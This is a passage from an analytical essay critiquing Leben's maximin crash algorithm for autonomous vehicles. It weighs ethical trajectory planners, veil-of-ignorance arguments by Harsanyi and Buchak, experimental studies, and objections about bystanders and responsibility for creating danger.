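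The contractarian version minimises the largest expected harm, provided that nobody else's expected harm exceeds a danger threshold. It must also obey the traffic code and may not endanger uninvolved people, for instance by driving onto the pavement. A utilitarian version minimises the sum of expected harms, and an egalitarian version also penalises unequal distributions. All three can give extra weight to some people's safety, based on public views about factors such as age group or type of road user. If the contractarian car cannot meet its threshold, it uses these weights to choose what to do.

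The threshold makes the number of people at risk matter again. If risk of death stands in for expected harm in Danaher's example, and everyone's safety has equal weight, staying on course gives four people a risk of 0.95, far above any plausible threshold. Swerving puts only the passenger above it. Taken literally, the method of Evans and colleagues would swerve where Leben's car would not. If there were only one pedestrian, their method would stay on course. In both cases it makes the same choice as a utilitarian car, although its central rule comes from Rawls's principles of justice. Evans and colleagues present the rules as a design and report no simulation comparing them.

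Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, did test a planner. At each step it generates many possible paths and estimates every road user's risk on each one, again by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm. The harm estimate, which they fitted to American crash data, uses speed, mass, and the angle and area of impact. Unlike Leben's h-value, it leaves out age. The planner rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path remains, then picks the path with the lowest cost. The risk part of that cost has four terms:

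- The Bayes term is the average risk across all road users, which is the utilitarian element.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power of at least one.
- The responsibility term discounts the risk to people who helped create the danger, partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop.

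In normal driving the planner adds costs for comfort and slow progress, but it considers only risk once no acceptable path is left.

Unlike Leben's rule, the planner's maximin term ignores how likely the harm is. Suppose one path has a 1 percent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.9, and another has an 80 percent chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5. The worst-off person's risk is 0.009 on the first path and 0.40 on the second. A car that applied maximin to these risks would take the first path, but the planner's maximin term favours the second. The planner's Bayes term favours the first. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier criticism that the planner's principles can oppose each other, as they do here.

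Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was only slightly higher under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. The risk to other road users was significantly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, though they still faced more risk than people in vehicles because collisions hurt them more. In the accidents that occurred in the simulation, however, the total harm to road users outside the car was similar under both planners, which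 the researchers put down to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

These results don't isolate the effect of maximin, because Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle equal weight and did not compare a version using maximin alone with one using the Bayes term alone. The selfish planner ignored other people entirely, so a planner that counted their risks in almost any way should have protected them better.

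A more recent system has the same limitation. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train driving software by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They trained it in a simulator on traffic that Waymo had recorded in six American cities. Risk was close to zero nearly all the time, so they had the software replay rare dangerous moments more often. They report that the trained software reduced risk more than their baseline methods while still driving well. But their ethical mode includes all three terms and their selfish mode includes none, so comparing the modes cannot show what maximin adds.

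The maximin term may add little to these results. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a planner without one in 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Its "collective" setting averages the risk to the car with the risk to everyone else, which amounts to minimising the total. Compared with a setting that considered only the car's risk, the collective setting raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The figures varied with how well other road users could predict what the car would do. A third setting, which considered only other people's risk, did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger.

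An essentially utilitarian planner can therefore shift risk from the people outside the car to the people in it, as Geisslinger and colleagues found. But the manoeuvres tested were mostly ordinary ones, such as merging and turning, where the two rules would often agree anyway. Testing Leben's prediction would require running one planner through the same dangerous scenarios twice, scoring each path first by the sum of everyone's risks and then by the highest individual risk.

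## Whether the original position supports maximin in a car

The argument for building maximin into a car has four steps:

1. Morality exists to produce cooperation among self-interested creatures, so the best moral theory is the one that does this most reliably.
2. The original position shows how to get that cooperation, because people who don't know who they are have no conflicting interests.
3. Self-interested people in the original position would choose maximin.
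4. A car that has to distribute risks of death should therefore follow maximin.

### Morality as a solution to cooperation problems

In chapter 3 of his book, Leben argues that talk of better and worse makes sense only relative to a goal. Engineers can call a steel suspension bridge objectively better than a glass one because they want the bridge to stay up. He thinks moral claims work the same way, with cooperation as the goal. In his view, moral intuitions evolved to enforce cooperation, and philosophers develop theories to tidy up those intuitions. He rejects Kant's view that moral commands bind people regardless of what they want, because he can't see how such a command could give anyone a reason to act.

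Even if that is the right account of where morality came from, cooperation need not be the only standard for judging a moral theory. Curiosity presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but people don't judge a theorem by whether it helps them survive. Crash dilemmas also fit the standard poorly, because Leben counts behaviour as cooperative when it leaves every player better off than if each pursued only their own interests, and in a crash dilemma, sparing one person means endangering another. He accepts that dilemmas are not cooperation problems and says his theory extends to them consistently. But two rules could give the same results in every cooperation problem and still give different results when extended to crashes.

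Leben also uses cooperation to choose between maximin and the utilitarian rule. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. Leben raises one player's reward for exploitation to 1,000 and calls the result the "Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma".

| Who cooperates | Ethan | Sean | Lowest | Sum |
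|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only Ethan | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Only Sean | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Left to themselves, the players get 1 each. Only mutual cooperation improves on that for both, and maximin selects it. The utilitarian rule requires Ethan to submit to exploitation because that brings the total payoff to 1,000. Leben concludes that the utilitarian rule fails to serve the purpose of morality.

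In a note, he admits that this involves a "potentially objectionable" move. The payoffs in a standard Prisoner's Dilemma only rank the outcomes, so the size of the gap between 1,000 and 3 would have no meaning. His objection works only if the payoffs measure how much each player gains on a shared scale. A utilitarian could also reject the test, or point out that if Sean gave up just three of his 1,000 units to the other player, both would be better off than if they had cooperated.

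Leben further claims that leximin produces cooperation in every cooperation game. If payoffs are final states, this is false. Suppose Sean starts out better off than Ethan:

| Who cooperates | Ethan | Sean | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Only Ethan | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Only Sean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

This is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by exploiting the other, and only mutual cooperation improves on the (1, 5) they would otherwise get for both of them. But leximin now selects the outcome where Ethan exploits Sean, because it has the highest minimum payoff, while the utilitarian rule selects cooperation.

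Leben can avoid this problem by measuring payoffs as changes from a prior state, as he proposes in chapter 4. If neither player cooperates in the prior state, each gains 1 from mutual cooperation and Sean loses 2 if he is exploited, so leximin selects mutual cooperation. But then the argument from cooperation requires payoffs to be changes, while the argument from the veil of ignorance works better if they are final states.

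### Harsanyi and the thick veil

Harsanyi defends the utilitarian rule by arguing that people in the original position would calculate the expected value of each option, multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. In chapter 4, Leben illustrates the argument with two ways of distributing goods among six people.

| Distribution | Payoffs | Lowest | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
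| Equal | 10 for each of six people | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal | 120 for one person, 0 for five | 0 | 20 |

Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would expect twice as much from the unequal distribution. Leben agrees that self-interested people should maximise expected value, and grants that Harsanyi is right if they know how many people receive each payoff. The same reasoning applies to the swerve case. With the earlier figures, someone equally likely to be the passenger or any of the four pedestrians has about a 0.79 chance of survival if the car swerves and 0.24 if it stays on course.

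Leben replies that the veil should guarantee complete anonymity by hiding the numbers too. The choosers would then know that the unequal distribution leaves some people with nothing, but not whether that means five people or five million. They couldn't assign probabilities, so he thinks they would choose cautiously. In his example, people who know that only one person in 50 is paralysed can treat paralysis as a 2 percent risk, but people who don't know the odds have to take a paralysed person's interests as their own.

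People's interests can coincide even if the veil doesn't hide the probabilities. If everyone faces the same 2 percent risk, for example, everyone wants the same rules. Leben himself describes the aim of the veil as giving each person an equal probability of being anyone, which is Harsanyi's premise.

A lack of probabilities doesn't by itself justify maximin either. A chooser could instead minimize her greatest possible regret. In the six-person example, choosing the equal distribution could leave her 110 units worse off than choosing the unequal one, if she turned out to be the lucky person. Choosing the unequal one could leave her only 10 units worse off, so she would choose it. Rawls thought maximin made sense only in special circumstances, such as when people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and the alternatives could be intolerable. A guaranteed 5 percent chance of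 survival is far from a satisfactory minimum, and a 1 percent chance is not much worse.

The thick veil also conflicts with leximin. To choose between (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) by leximin, the choosers have to know how many people receive 1. Behind a thick veil they can see only that some people get 1 and others get 2, so the two options look identical. Maximin+ is the tie-breaking rule that fits this ignorance, but Leben abandoned it because it passes up Pareto improvements. He accepts that numbers can matter behind a thick veil when the losses are equal, but if the choosers can count people to break a tie, they have the information they need to calculate Harsanyi's probabilities.

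The algorithm also treats chance inconsistently. If Leben's choosers ignored probabilities altogether, they would see only that someone could die on every path, and could not choose between the paths. They therefore consider each person's probability of surviving, but ignore the probability of being one person rather than another. Behind the veil, both probabilities affect whether the chooser herself will survive, and it is hard to see why she should use one and ignore the other.

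### Chances as goods, and other attitudes to risk

Keeling has criticised the algorithm on related grounds. He notes that survival is a primary good but that a probability of survival is not obviously one, so the people in this original position are choosing between gambles on a primary good. Leben could answer that everyone wants a better chance of living, whatever else they want. That seems right, but it raises the question of whether maximin is a sensible way to choose between gambles.

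Keeling's argument appeals to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. Under its continuity axiom, if someone prefers C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Keeling relies on the closely related Archimedean property, which implies that a gamble between A and C is better than B if the chance of A is small enough.

Suppose a person can choose a guaranteed 5% chance of survival, or a gamble that almost always gives her a 99% chance but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving her only 1%. Nearly anyone would take the gamble. Maximin rules it out because its worst outcome is 1%, and would still rule it out if the chance of that outcome were one in a trillion. The ranking flips only when that chance is zero, so no odds make the two options equally good under maximin.

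Leben's thick veil avoids this objection, because the continuity axiom concerns known probabilities and the veil hides them. A defender of Rawls might also reject continuity for disasters such as slavery, since perhaps no amount of money justifies risking them. This reply is hard to apply to a crash, because B is itself a 95 percent chance of death.

One can also reject Harsanyi's conclusion without accepting maximin. Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) keeps Harsanyi's framework but lets people care more about bad outcomes than good ones. A person starts with the payoff she is sure to get, then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that much. The weight is the probability itself for someone neutral about risk, and might be its square for someone cautious. Maximin is the extreme case, in which improvements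 that aren't guaranteed have no weight.

In the six-person example, the cautious person values the unequal distribution at 120 × (1/6)², or about 3.3, so she prefers the guaranteed 10, as Rawls would. In the swerve case, she values staying on course at 0.05 + 0.94 × (1/5)², or about 0.09, and swerving at 0.01 + 0.98 × (4/5)², or about 0.64, so she wants the car to swerve. She would prefer staying on course only if the weight were the probability raised to a power above 14, which gives an 80 percent chance of a benefit only about 4 percent of its full weight. Buchak counts a very wide range of attitudes to risk as rational, so this one may be rational too, but it is far beyond ordinary caution.

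Buchak derives a moral view that gives extra weight to the worse off while still counting everyone. A car programmed to follow it would, up to a limit, accept somewhat fewer expected survivors to help the person in most danger.

### What people choose behind a veil

In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Huang, Greene and Bazerman had participants reason behind a veil of ignorance, imagining that they did not know who they would be, and then respond to a dilemma. These participants made more utilitarian choices than others did in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a real donation to one of two charities and a policy decision about self-driving cars. The researchers ruled out some other explanations, including anchoring and probabilistic reasoning. They had described earlier results of this kind, in *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*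 (2017), as "contrary to the Rawlsian account".

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, found something closer to what Rawls expected. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, with fields of unequal quality and an AI assistant to help. The other three members were computer-controlled, though most participants believed they were human. The participant chose whether the assistant would help whoever was worst placed or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

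In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst placed were 9.3 times as high behind the veil of ignorance, but the analysis included only 209 people, so the plausible range was wide, from 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. The effect was not significant in a study that labelled the rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only bar charts of the results, so the wording evidently matters.

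The researchers then gave people a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst placed did so again when it was against their own interest, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position the first time.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. When someone is certain to die whatever happens, helping the worst-off person doesn't favour either option, and leximin saves the greater number, as the utilitarian rule does. So the finding that more people chose to save the many isn't evidence against Leben's rule. In the harvesting game, helping the worst placed did reduce the total, but participants could earn a bonus of at most £1.50 from the harvest and had only two rules to choose from. In earlier laboratory work that Weidinger and colleagues cite, people supported rules that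 guarantee everyone a minimum and then raise the total. Neither team reports a test like the swerve case, where a difference of a few percentage points in the worst-off person's chance of survival outweighs several lives.

People's reasons also differed from those of Leben's choosers, who act only from self-interest. In the first harvesting study, mentions of fairness explained about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent.

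Leben can reply that unfavourable experimental results don't count against him, because the contract is hypothetical. It concerns what fully rational, self-interested people would agree to, while experiments measure what real people choose, and he points out that many adults don't recognise their own long-term interests. But if he makes this reply, he also can't cite favourable results as support.

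### From institutions to a single crash

Philosophers disagree about which institutions Rawls's principles govern. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024), some apply them only to institutions with legal force, which excludes private companies. On that view, the principles would cover a law on crash behaviour but not a manufacturer's own software.

Leben thinks the original position applies wherever interests conflict, including in a single decision, because he believes Rawls found the abstract structure of cooperation. He compares this to Leonhard Euler's solution to the puzzle of the seven bridges of Königsberg, which asked whether anyone could walk through the city crossing each bridge once. Euler ignored the details of the city and looked only at how the bridges connected the pieces of land.

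Maximin can give a different result when it is applied to the choice of a law rather than to a single crash. Suppose everyone in a city is equally likely to end up as the passenger or as any of the pedestrians in a crash like the swerve case. Everyone then has a 0.24 chance of surviving such a crash if the law tells cars to stay on course, and a 0.79 chance if it tells them to swerve. Maximin selects the swerving law, because it gives even the person with the worst prospects a better chance, but selects staying on course when applied to the crash itself. In reality the roles are less evenly spread, and someone who rode everywhere and never walked would be worse off under the swerving law. But most passengers are also pedestrians for part of the day, and Leben needs a reason to apply the rule after the roles are fixed rather than before.

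Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use a similar argument to defend minimising harm. If owners could choose their cars' settings, each would do best by protecting the occupants, whatever other owners did, but everyone would then be in more danger than if all cars minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude from this second Prisoner's Dilemma that the law should impose a single setting. They think that a self-interested person, not knowing what position she will occupy in a future accident, should treat every position as equally likely and choose the rule that minimises harm. This is Harsanyi's reasoning, but it relies on ordinary ignorance of the future instead of the veil. Ordinary ignorance is weaker, since a person who never travels by car already knows that she won't be an occupant in a crash.

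Any such law would also need a justification that citizens can share. Brändle and Schmidt use Rawls's later work in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021) to argue that regulation affecting people's lives and bodily safety cannot rest on one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religion, philosophy or worldview that reasonable citizens may reject. They cite Leben's 2017 article among proposals that often rest on such a doctrine. They would instead start from moral commitments that all reasonable citizens share, and accept a crash rule only if it fits the most coherent system of those commitments.

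Leben would resist this, because he regards moral problems as engineering problems with objective solutions and warns against building robots from a "sampler platter" of popular intuitions. But people who disagree about religion still agree that a bridge should stay up, while they don't agree on what morality is for. Kantians, utilitarians and many religious believers deny that it exists only to produce cooperation. Brändle and Schmidt don't rule out maximin, but its supporters would have to argue for it from premises these groups accept.

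### Bystanders and people who create the danger

The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White object to both Leben's kind of reasoning and Gogoll and Müller's. They compare Gogoll and Müller's to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which doctors kill healthy people chosen at random and use each person's organs to save two or more patients. The lottery would improve everyone's chance of survival, but almost everyone finds it monstrous. Hübner and White think a self-driving car should likewise not bring uninvolved people into a crash, for instance by driving into a café to save its occupants. A contractarian chooser has no reason to exempt the café's customers, since she could as easily be an occupant of the car as one of them. Maximin would send the car into a customer who would have a 6 percent chance of survival if hit, to spare a passenger who would otherwise have a 5 percent chance.

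Hübner and White give two definitions of an uninvolved person without choosing between them. Under the first, it is someone whom the crash would not affect if the car took no action. Under the second, it is someone with a stronger claim to safety, perhaps because she stayed out of traffic and could reasonably expect to be safe where she was. The definitions can give different results in the swerve case. If holding course counts as taking no action, the passenger is uninvolved under the first definition, and the car should hit the pedestrians. Under the second, the passenger and the pedestrians in the road are all plausibly part of the traffic, and therefore involved. Hübner and White's rule for involved people is to minimise harm, so the car should then swerve. The first definition is also hard to apply to a machine that adjusts its steering several times a second.

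Leben comes closest to a reply in his argument against libertarians, who hold that people have a duty not to harm others but no duty to help them. He objects that this view gives nobody a reason to cooperate in the "stag hunt", a game in which two hunters can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. The objection doesn't apply to Hübner and White, who keep a duty to reduce harm and only limit whom the car may harm in doing so. They can even claim that their limit helps cooperation, since people are more likely to accept driverless cars if they feel safe on the pavement.

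Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that responsibility for the danger also matters. In one of his cases, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop in time, and can avoid them only by steering onto a footpath where a man named Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to hit Sven, even though that would save more people. The students don't deserve to die, but they took the risk, and it would be unfair to make Sven bear the consequences. Maximin doesn't account for who took the risk, so it would require hitting Sven if his chance of survival were slightly better than theirs.

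Leben's choosers might have reason to adopt Kauppinen's principle. Leben allows them to know general facts about psychology, including the effect of incentives, and a rule that protected reckless people by shifting harm to others could encourage recklessness. But this effect on incentives is a reason for a general policy, and an algorithm that uses only the survival chances in the current crash cannot take it into account.

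By default, Kauppinen would have the car place the higher risk on its user rather than on an innocent outsider. If the four pedestrians in the swerve case stumbled into the road through no fault of their own, he would have the car hit the wall. If they were racing one another, it probably should not, but a car would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Kauppinen thinks human drivers are better at such judgments. He counts this as a reason to limit automated driving where cars mix closely with people, to be weighed against the lives that automation would save.
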